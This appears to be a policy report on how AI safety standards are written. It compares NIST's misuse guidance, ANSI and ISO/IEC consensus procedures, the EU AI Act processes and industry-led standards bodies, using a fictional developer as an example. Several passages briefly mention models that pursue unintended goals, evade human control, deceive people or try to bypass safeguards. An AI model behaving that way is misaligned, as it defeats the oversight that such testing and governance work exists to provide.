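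In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked NIST to recommend that companies determine unacceptable risk levels before they measure. Otherwise, a company could see its results first and then pick a tolerance that they satisfy. The poor quality of the measurements is a reasonable argument against NIST setting a single number, but not against asking each company to commit to its own number in advance.

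### Practices ahead of the science

Both NIST drafts list seven challenges, including that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities or judge safeguards under real conditions. The AI Alliance complained that NIST then made recommendations as if these problems were already solved, and wanted the agency to call for research instead. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, proposed labelling practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. It also warned that unrealistic expectations, even in voluntary guidance, could expose companies to undue legal risk.

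In response, NIST added a footnote saying that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with present science, in which case the practices may serve mainly to make progress towards them. It also added an appendix describing kinds of tests, from written questions to laboratory work, and how much each can prove. The appendix gives Tarn better instructions for its uplift study than it would have had in 2024. But NIST did not mark individual practices as established or experimental, so developers still have to work out for themselves which advice rests on good evidence.

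The second draft is more precise than the first on one technical point. In the first draft, NIST asked for a description of each test "in enough detail to reproduce it". Stanford HAI found this too vague and suggested naming the elements: data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (settings that affect the model's answers) and evaluator models (models that grade them). The second draft lists the same five items in the same order. NIST did not adopt Stanford's larger request that developers release test code and other materials where they could.

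### Open models and the comparison with existing tools

A developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, monitor how people use it or suspend an abusive user. Several practices in Objectives 5 and 6 depend on those powers, and the AI Alliance argued that these practices disproportionately burden open models. Mozilla, which develops open-source software, read the first draft as focused on closed models from large technology companies. *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*, from the think tank TechFreedom, asked NIST to state which practices applied to open models and which to closed ones.

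Schuett and colleagues also wanted open-weight models treated separately, but more strictly. Because releasing weights is irreversible and users can remove the safeguards, they thought developers should assess highly capable models more extensively before releasing their weights. They also thought developers should not release the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones.

NIST did not adopt either proposal. In the second draft, it told developers to take differences in release strategy into account when monitoring. For open weights, it suggested working with the websites that host models and giving outsiders a way to report misuse. It also suggested offering a model through an online service first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. These changes make the guidance easier for an open developer to follow, but an open developer, unlike a closed one, still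 has to get the decision right before release.

The AI Alliance also asked for a marginal risk approach, which counts only the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. In the first draft, NIST had already told developers to compare a model's help with the alternatives available to an attacker, and in the second it extended this principle to the whole document. Tarn would therefore count the 15 points over existing models, not the 25 points over a search engine.

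The argument for this comparison is that holding back a model does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison can miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. If three successive models each add 15 percentage points to the novices' success rate, and each becomes part of the baseline for the next, the rate rises by 45 points although no developer reports more than 15. NIST recommends updating risk estimates when the wider situation changes, but its draft has no practice for adding up the increases. Tarn could track the total itself by continuing to report the result for the group with only a search engine.

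### Other companies and other dangers

The first draft was almost entirely about the company that trains a model. The AI Alliance pointed out that a skill such as summarising can be harmless when applied to a restaurant's lunch menu but sensitive when applied to terrorist threats. The developer can't foresee every use, and the business that builds the application is often better placed to manage how the model is used.

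NIST added a section with a short paragraph on each of eight groups, including cloud providers, websites that host models, businesses that adapt models, app stores and outside evaluators. A cloud provider can help protect a model's weights, for example, and an app store can write and enforce rules against misuse. The section largely met the request for wider coverage, but NIST did not say how to divide responsibility when, say, Tarn's customer removes a warning that Tarn had recommended.

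It was also unclear which models the guidance covered. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the order's conditions on size and training method. Excluding narrow models, such as those trained only on biological sequences, left about 120. They thought few, if any, posed serious risks. They suggested that developers follow more extensive practices for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and a lighter version for smaller ones. In the second draft, NIST keeps the order's definition and says only that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources.

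Other commenters wanted the guidance to cover more kinds of risk. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked NIST in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to address systems of several AI agents, where misuse of one can spread to others. The Center for AI Policy wanted a separate document on loss of control and on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The order's definition includes models that could evade human control, but the seven objectives contain no practices for a model that does so without a human attacker. NIST kept the document limited to deliberate misuse and made its limits more explicit, which the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted as practical for a single text.

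### The two finished companions

NIST had already covered some of the missing subjects in AI 600-1, its companion on generative AI. That document covers twelve risks, including help with weapons, false statements presented as fact, privacy breaches, harmful bias and intellectual property violations. NIST suggests just over 200 actions to manage them, grouped under the four headings of the AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. In the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST referred developers to AI 600-1 for bias and hallucination. SIIA (2024) called AI 600-1 "a strong foundation" for further work when it was still a draft.

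SP 800-218A, the companion on secure software, is narrower and more technical. It recommends, for instance, that developers protect model weights and training data from theft and tampering, and check training data for signs of manipulation before using it. Tarn could use SP 800-218A for much of the detail that Objective 3 lacks, but it would not help Tarn decide whether a properly secured model is too dangerous to release.

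### Whether an outsider could check compliance

Anyone can use public material to check a few of the practices in AI 800-1, namely whether a developer has published a transparency report, a policy on reported flaws, a promise to good-faith researchers and terms for paying those who find flaws. The more important evidence is in the developer's internal records, and NIST lets the developer decide who sees them. The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to clarify which records companies should share beyond the public reports.

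Outsiders often cannot check published test results. Stanford HAI cited a May 2024 index in which only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. It also pointed out that repeating a developer's test is a weaker check than letting outsiders choose their own tests, because the developer may have tested for the wrong thing.

Suppose Tarn does give an auditor all its records. She could confirm that Tarn wrote a threat profile for novices, recalculate the uplift study's margin of error, and ask why the red team had only two weeks. She could judge whether Tarn had carried out each practice and whether its reasoning was careless. She would find it much harder to conclude that Tarn had failed to comply, because the draft gives no fixed meaning to words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "proportionate", and Tarn may replace any practice with one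 of its own. NIST suggests that outside evaluators could help define standards for managing misuse risk and develop reliable audit procedures, so it did not regard the draft as a finished audit standard.

The auditor would have more evidence to assess if Tarn prepared a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in nuclear energy and aviation already prepare them. Schuett and colleagues wanted one before each release of the most capable models. NIST did not add safety cases to the second draft, although many of the records the draft lists could go into one. The auditor would also need a limit that Tarn had written down before the tests. Under the first draft, Tarn would have recorded one for each threat profile, and the auditor could have compared the test results with it.

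## What counts as consensus, and how standards bodies reach it

US federal policy defines a consensus standard by how it was developed, regardless of its content or how demanding it is. Biden's order directed NIST to promote "consensus industry standards", so the federal definition is the obvious measure of how close NIST's own guidance came to being a consensus standard.

### The federal definition

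In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards rather than government-written ones in their purchasing and regulation. An agency can depart from this where such a standard would be unlawful or impractical, but it must then explain why in a report sent through NIST to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies. The Act gave the force of statute to a policy that OMB had already set out in Circular A-119.

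The revised circular (OMB, 2016) defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes of its process. Suppose such a body wants to write a standard for uplift studies, such as the one the fictional developer Tarn ran on its new model.

Openness means interested parties can take part on equal terms and see how the process works. Tarn, its rivals, a university laboratory and a biosecurity charity would all need to be able to join. Balance means a broad range of parties is meaningfully involved and no single interest dominates the decisions. If twenty developers joined and the charity was the only other participant, the process would be open but not balanced.

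Due process requires the body to publish its policies, give adequate notice of meetings and leave people enough time to study drafts. It must also let participants read each other's objections and have an impartial way to settle conflicts. The appeals requirement covers complaints about procedure. If the body had ignored the charity's objection, the charity could ask for an impartial hearing, but it could not demand one merely because it lost the argument.

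OMB defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". The definition sets no percentage and does not mention a vote, but it requires the standards body to consider comments and objections fairly and openly while agreement is forming.

The same attributes also matter in antitrust law. Competitors who meet to agree on technical rules risk breaking that law, and a 2004 statute gives standards bodies some protection. Contreras (2019) describes a dispute in which NSS, a company that tests security software, sued AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for such tests. Symantec, a principal member of AMTSO, asked the court to dismiss the claim that its conduct was illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of its effects. The Justice Department intervened in June 2019 to oppose the dismissal, arguing that nobody had yet established whether AMTSO had the openness, balance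 and other attributes that the statute requires. An organisation that calls its documents standards may therefore still have to prove in court that it has these attributes.

### Balance and objections under ANSI's rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the bodies that write most American standards, and approves their texts as American National Standards if they followed its procedures. Its *Essential Requirements*, last reissued in January 2025 (ANSI, 2025), turn OMB's general attributes into working rules.

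To balance its voting membership, the standards body sorts members into interest categories, including producers, users and a general interest group. No category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on a committee dealing with other subjects. A committee of 24 writing a safety standard for dual-use models could have at most eight members from developers.

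The one-third limit is flexible. ANSI calls it the historical criterion and can approve a different formula. A committee that lacks balance must seek more members but can keep working. ANSI also doesn't require a test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing.

Low turnout weakens it further. ANSI's example of an acceptable voting rule requires a majority of members to return a ballot, counting abstentions, and two-thirds of those voting yes or no to approve. In the committee of 24, thirteen ballots would be enough. If one of the thirteen abstained, eight of the other twelve votes would approve the text, and the eight developers could cast all eight. This would require eleven members to be absent, which is unlikely on a contested subject, but attendance costs money, and the members with the least money are the most likely to be absent.

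The rules for handling objections offer better protection. The body must try to resolve each relevant objection that comes with a negative vote or in the public comment period, and must tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. It then reports unresolved objections to all the voting members, who can change their votes after reading them. An objector who thinks the body skipped a step can appeal to the body and, after that, to ANSI. Procedural appeals can also cover whether a technical issue got a proper hearing, so they involve some of the substance as well as the procedure.

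### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is the American member of ISO. Engineers from companies and universities draft the texts in working groups, but companies can't vote. Each country has one vote, however many AI developers it has. International associations can take part as "liaisons", which lets them comment but not vote.

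The 2026 edition of the joint directives of ISO/IEC lays down the path from idea to standard:

| Stage | What happens | Default period for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start, and at least four or five promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | None |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft until the chair finds consensus | 8 weeks for each draft |
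| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft and comment on it | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes within six weeks | None |

An optional preliminary stage comes before these stages. Committees can also skip stages, for instance by going directly from a successful enquiry vote to publication if the draft needs no technical changes.

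The periods in the table add up to 38 weeks, or 266 days, at their default lengths. Biden gave NIST 270 days for everything, so an ISO committee on the ordinary path with the same deadline would have had four days left to write the standard and answer the comments.

An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. An older ISO planning guide gives three years for the default track and two for the accelerated one, and *Opplæringstrinn II*, training slides from Norway's national standards body, Standard Norge, also gives up to 36 months for the default track. Under the current directives, the central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though the committee can obtain one extension of up to a year.

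At the committee stage, the chair judges whether there is general agreement and doesn't have to count votes. ISO and IEC define general agreement as the absence of "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and the other officers also decide whether an opponent belongs to an important part of those interests. They have to hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can go ahead, and the opponent can appeal. When the chair is in doubt about whether there is general agreement, a two-thirds vote of the participating members can settle the question.

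### One ballot in numbers

To pass the enquiry and approval stages, a draft standard needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the countries that have signed up for active work in the committee) to be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast to be negative.

If only thirty participating members vote, with 21 for the draft and 9 against, the draft has 70 per cent support and passes the two-thirds test. But the draft still fails, because 30 per cent of the votes are negative and the limit is one-quarter.

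If one opponent changed sides, the result would be 22 to 8 and the draft would still fail, with just under 27 per cent against. If two did, the result would be 23 to 7 and it would pass. The draft would also pass if two opponents abstained, because abstentions do not count and the result would be 21 to 7, exactly one-quarter against. A negative vote counts only if it comes with technical comments.

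When only participating members vote, the two-thirds test adds nothing, since a draft with no more than a quarter against must have at least three-quarters in favour. When other countries vote too, a draft can pass the one-quarter test with less than three-quarters of participating members in favour. If six countries outside the committee joined the original ballot and all voted yes, the 9 negative votes would be one-quarter of 36, and the draft would pass even though no committee member had changed its vote. ISO points out in its guide to voting that the one-quarter test includes countries that had no part in developing the standard.

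DIS 29500, a draft standard for office documents based on Microsoft's file format, failed a fast-track ballot that ended in September 2007. The national bodies met to deal with the comments and then had 30 days to change their votes. According to Quality Digest, 75 per cent of the participating members ended up in favour, and 14 per cent of all votes were negative. The procedure had forced another round of argument, but the draft still became a standard within months.

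### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard from this system is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, less than two months after Biden's order. An organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can ask an outside certification body to audit whether its management of AI meets the standard.

Tarn would need an AI policy, named people responsible for carrying it out, and a documented process for assessing and treating risks. It would also have to assess how its systems affect individuals and society, conduct internal audits, have senior managers review its work regularly, and have a way of correcting faults. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. Tarn could leave some of them out if it recorded its reasons.

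Tarn must establish criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, a requirement that fills a gap in the second draft of AI 800-1. An auditor who found no such criteria could record a failure to conform.

But Tarn would choose the criteria. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a developer to run an uplift study, hire a red team of a certain quality, protect its weights against a particular kind of thief or hold back a model above a given level of capability. The committee wrote it as much for a hospital buying a scheduling tool as for the developer of a large language model. A certificate is evidence that Tarn manages AI risks in an orderly way but, unlike the safety mark on a kettle, it is not evidence that the product is safe to release.

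The process was therefore stronger than NIST's, but the content was less detailed on the dangers that the order singled out. A text meant for every kind of AI user and acceptable to most countries was unlikely to cover nerve agents in depth.

### NIST's guidance against the five criteria

NIST's method of consultation satisfies some of OMB's attributes in part:

| Criterion | NIST's practice | Verdict |
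|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone can usually comment, but not on every text | Partly met |
| Balance | No interest categories and no limit on any group's share | Not assured |
| Due process | Notice and time to comment, but no duty to answer each objection | Partly met |
| Appeals | No impartial hearing of complaints about the procedure | Not met |
| Consensus | NIST decides, without a vote or any other test of general agreement | Not met |

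NIST does well on openness when it publishes a draft and asks for comments, because anyone can respond without being a member or paying a fee. It did this twice for AI 800-1 but apparently not for the incident practices of October 2026, so its openness varies by document.

Balance is harder to judge, because OMB's test is about who dominates the decision, and in NIST's process only NIST decides. Companies and charities have no vote, but they can still influence the text. Large developers test models with NIST's AI centre, sit in its consortium and can pay people to write comments. NIST has no rule for deciding when their share of the input has become too large.

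Due process fails mainly in how objections are handled. ANSI's rules entitle an objector to a written answer with reasons, while a commenter on AI 800-1 had to guess the response by comparing the two drafts. Commenters also cannot always read each other's views, since CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2. Comment periods are sometimes short by the formal system's standards. The four drafts of April 2024 were open for 34 days, while ANSI's bodies must allow at least 60 days in total if an interested party in a World Trade Organization member state asks, except for urgent problems of safety, health or the environment.

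The lack of an appeal matters because appeals are how participants enforce the other criteria. If NIST had overlooked a comment from the charity, the charity could have written again, complained to a member of Congress or published its criticism, but it could not have asked an impartial panel to send the draft back.

NIST falls short on the last criterion, even though OMB does not require a vote. A chair at ISO can also declare consensus without one, but the chair has to determine whether the participants agree, and an opponent can challenge that finding. NIST makes no such finding. On open-weight models, for example, the AI Alliance and the Centre for the Governance of AI took opposing positions. NIST's answer may well have been a sensible compromise, but nobody asked the two sides whether they could accept it.

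None of this makes the guidance improper, since OMB lets an agency write its own standard where no suitable consensus standard exists. OMB also mentions that the agency can apply the five principles when it does. NIST could have applied more of them to AI 800-1 without giving up control of the text, for example by publishing answers to objections.

NIST continues to write guidance in the usual way. On 24 November 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked for public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about the kind of study that Tarn ran. NIST has also begun to use the word "consensus" more loosely, in the everyday sense that the people at a meeting mostly agreed. In February 2026 a network of government bodies, with members from nine countries and the European Union, issued what NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,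 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations. It grew out of a meeting with industry and technical organisations in San Diego two months earlier. NIST's announcement mentions no vote or appeal, and adds that the result reflects many of CAISI's own efforts.

### Two routes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union used a standards body and a convened process at the same time under the same law, which allows a rare comparison of the two. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the law as regulating AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. "High-risk" systems include those used in recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. General-purpose models are the large models that underlie chatbots and many other applications, and they overlap heavily with the dual-use foundation models in Biden's order.

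For high-risk systems, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the Commission's request to support a law. They gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. For general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office convened outside experts to draft a Code of Practice.

| | JTC 21 | Code of Practice |
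|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
| Start | Commission request, May 2023 | First plenary, September 2024 |
| Original deadline | April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| Outcome | Missed the deadline; work continued into 2026 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Participants | Experts sent by national standards bodies, with other organisations in liaison | About 1,000 people and organisations |
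| Who settled the text | National standards bodies, by vote | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who then judged it | The Commission | The Commission and a board of member states |

The Code was finished 283 days after its first plenary, 69 days late. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and published three drafts before the final text. Participants sent written comments and attended meetings, and companies that develop the models had additional workshops with the chairs. There was no vote. The method resembles NIST's, except that the AI Office had outside experts draft the text, while NIST uses its own staff. That probably made the Code look less like the Commission's own work, but anybody who disagreed with the chairs still had no way to overrule them.

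JTC 21 was writing several standards, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, and the law they had to support was still changing in the first year. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by giving delayed drafts to small groups of experts and letting drafts that passed their enquiry ballot be published without a separate final vote.

The legislators then postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the delays as sixteen and twelve months. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the purpose was to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" ready before the rules took effect, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI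 regulations until end of 2027*.

The late standards were the official reason for the delay and a real one, though perhaps not the only one. TRT World mentions reports that large technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. In *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, an article for the Norwegian outlet Digi.no, a member of JTC 21 agrees that the delay is meant to give time for the standards, but tells companies to keep preparing because the requirements have not changed. The member discloses that they also advise companies on compliance. People with that mix of roles are common in standards work because their employers or clients will pay for their time.

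The committee's formal procedure did not prevent criticism about openness either. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The national bodies have a vote, unlike NIST's commenters, but a citizen outside both groups might find NIST's work easier to follow because it publishes most of its drafts online.

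### Whether standards bodies are too slow for AI

The EU's experience is the best evidence for the common complaint that traditional standards bodies cannot keep up with AI, though slow standard-setting affects other fields too. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for making a European standard from six years to four. The Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and wider use of specifications written elsewhere. It would also clarify when it can use "common specifications", its fallback when standards are not ready. Four years is still a long time in AI, where NIST was revising its guidance on misuse after six months.

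Standards take years to develop, but the complaint that this is too slow holds only if their content goes out of date in that time, the procedure causes the delay, and the faster alternative produces something.

How fast a standard ages depends on what it specifies. A standard that fixed the questions for testing a model's knowledge of virology could be useless within a year, once the questions had leaked into training data or every model could answer them. ISO/IEC 42001 has aged much better, because the need to assign responsibility and review decisions does not change with each model. In its circular, OMB prefers performance standards, which state the required result and leave the method open. These should also last longer. Tarn's limit of ten percentage points over existing tools is a rule of this type, since new models would change the tests and the baseline but not the limit. The complaint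 is therefore much stronger against detailed test methods than against rules on who decides, what they record and what result they must show.

The default ballots and comment periods at ISO and IEC take 38 weeks, about a quarter of the 36-month limit. The rest is spent on drafting, meetings and answering comments. Some of that is also procedure, since a committee has to respond to every comment. But much of the delay comes from disagreement or ignorance about the subject, and an agency that wrote the text alone would face the same ignorance. NIST listed seven unsolved problems in its own drafts on misuse, and a shorter ballot would not have solved any of them.

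Convening is the faster way to get a draft, but it does not always produce a final version. The Code of Practice and the Cybersecurity Framework were both finished in about a year or less. Developers' legal duties were to begin on 2 August 2025, which gave everyone working on the Code a reason to agree, and NIST could base the Framework on existing standards. AI 800-1 had neither advantage after Biden's order was revoked. It still has no final version more than two years after its first draft, by which time an ISO project on the accelerated track would be due for publication.

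Standards bodies also have faster alternatives to a full standard. For a subject that is still developing, an ISO or IEC committee can publish a Technical Specification, which skips the enquiry stage and needs a two-thirds vote of the participating members in an eight-week ballot. For an urgent market need, it can publish a Publicly Available Specification, including by adopting a document that an outside organisation has already written. Committees can also publish competing specifications. These documents reflect less agreement than a full standard, which seems right for tests that nobody expects to last.

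Defenders of the full procedure reply that its slowness makes a standard legitimate and lasting. The argument about legitimacy is persuasive where interests conflict, as they do over whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models, because one side will lose something whichever way the decision goes. A company or charity that has seen its objection answered and lost a vote has less reason to call the outcome arbitrary. But slowness itself contributes little to this. The right to an answer, a count of who agrees and an appeal all help, and a committee could provide them more quickly if it met more often. Slowness can also do harm, because a process that lasts three years favours organisations that can pay someone to attend throughout.

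The claim about lasting is weaker, because a vote is only one way to make a standard last. A change of president could strand AI 800-1 and had no effect on ISO/IEC 42001, which belongs to no government. But NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which like AI 800-1 came from convening rather than a vote, has survived for over twelve years and several administrations, supported by a statute and many users who rely on it.

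### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to combine the two methods in its "zero drafts" pilot, announced in March 2025. The agency does the early work by convening, then hands the text to a standards body. NIST says that people it consulted wanted AI standards soon but also wanted contributions from many kinds of experts who do not normally take part in standards work, and that these demands are hard to meet together.

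NIST first asks which topics matter most. For each one it picks, it publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises that after further comments. It also draws on its consortium and on listening sessions that outside groups organise, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by the project's leader, Dunietz. He calls the project "pre-standardization". The drafts remain NIST's proposals, which a standards body can change or reject.

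NIST offered four topics and chose two. One is the documentation of data sets and models for the public, with templates listing what a developer should or could disclose. The other is testing and evaluation, for which NIST published a detailed outline in July 2025. The draft will give organisations a general framework for planning tests without prescribing particular methods. This is a good choice for a formal standard, given the reasoning about ageing, but it leaves out the detail that a developer like Tarn most lacks. Neither topic directly addresses the misuse of dual-use models.

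The first full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026, sixteen months after the announcement. The comment period ran to 16 September, and NIST plans to submit a final version to a standards body after further input (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation*, 2026). Comments on this draft become part of the public record, which is an improvement on AI 800-2.

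If NIST submitted the draft to ISO and IEC at the end of 2026 and the committee took the usual three years, the standard would appear at the end of 2029, almost five years after the pilot began. A good zero draft should cut that time, since the working group would start with a nearly complete text. The committee could also skip the committee stage if its experts already agreed. The proposal, enquiry and approval ballots would still take 30 weeks at their default lengths.

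The saving depends on whether the people NIST consulted are the people who later vote. A draft written mostly with American companies and researchers could meet objections from national bodies that had no part in it, and the committee would have to reopen questions NIST thought were settled. NIST expects changes at that stage. An early test will be how much of the documentation template remains after its first formal ballot.

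## Standards bodies run by the developers themselves

Developers have also founded organisations to write safety standards. By late 2026 there were two, the Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a third with a much wider scope. In each case developers help write the standards they would be expected to follow.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

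Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, three months before Biden's order. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time, and most would meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the group.

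The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. Its staff publish reports on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous biological knowledge and how to write a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The Forum's members have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats. With several donors, they also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. The Forum cannot inspect or fine a member, and a member that ignores its reports faces no penalty.

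OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation in June 2026. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses open-source software projects, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria an outside assessor can check. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 requires developers to have criteria for acceptable risk. An Appia specification could list the records that would show that Tarn, a fictional developer, had chosen those criteria before running its tests.

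The specifications are also meant to be modular, so if Tarn's cloud provider had passed an assessment of how it protects model weights, Tarn's customers could rely on that result without repeating the work. This approach could supply much of what an auditor would find missing from NIST's draft on misuse. But Appia can't make anyone undergo an assessment, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention who pays for the foundation or who votes on its texts.

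### The Hassabis proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called on the United States to establish a Frontier AI Standards Body. He wanted the federal government to oversee it and expected industry to provide most of its money, because it would need to hire expensive experts and run large tests. TechCentral reported that independent experts would hold a majority on the board, but Hassabis wrote only that the board would include them, along with representatives of open-source developers.

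The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Its developer would share it for review "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this sets a maximum, so a developer could comply by sharing the model the day before release.

The reviewers would test for skills useful in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Hassabis suggested updating the tests about every quarter. The body would consult developers on the early versions, but should eventually write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the dangers grew, it could also coordinate a slowdown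 among developers.

Sharing would be voluntary in the first phase. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough, or what law would make them compulsory.

Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would protect start-ups and universities from the cost. But the thresholds would rise as AI improved. In two years, a smaller company might release, without a review, a model that was as capable as one that would need a review today and just as useful to someone planning an attack. Biden's definition avoided this problem because it did not rank models against one another.

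### How FINRA works

Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by member fees, that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses people who sell securities and watches the markets for manipulation. FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had done similar work since 1939.

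Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Until 1983, a broker could instead choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, but Congress then ended that option. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore can't leave and keep trading.

The SEC supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment, and most need SEC approval before they take effect. The SEC can also change existing FINRA rules on its own initiative.

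If FINRA's enforcement staff think a firm has broken a rule, they bring a complaint before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private organisation to put a company out of business without prior government review. A private AI body that could keep a developer's main product off the market might well face the same objection.

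The AI proposal has few of these features in its voluntary phase and more in its compulsory one. The version that the companies were planning by September 2026 has fewer still:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis: voluntary phase | Hassabis: compulsory phase | Companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory participation | Yes, for nearly all brokers dealing with the public | No | Yes, for frontier models deployed in the US | No law requires it; membership rules undecided |
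| Government supervision | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Yes, but no supervising agency named | Yes, but no supervising agency named | None |
| Fines | Yes | None proposed | None proposed | Enforcement powers not announced |
| Exclusion from the market | Yes, by expelling the firm | No | Yes, by failing the model | Enforcement powers not announced |

Even in the compulsory phase, the AI body would lack FINRA's milder penalties. It could keep a dangerous model off the market, but Hassabis proposed no penalty for a developer that reported an incident three weeks late. FINRA would fine a broker for a fault of that size. A body that can only block models will probably leave small faults unpunished.

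Other developers made different proposals about who could block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's framework the evaluator could not do so, while Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a deployment, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. Hassabis's compulsory phase falls between the two, because a model that failed the private body's tests could not enter the US market.

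### From federal oversight to a private body

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Gold (2026) notes in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

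The companies continued without the government. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In a policy statement that month, OpenAI promised to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

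According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought that NIST's AI centre, which already does this, lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests.

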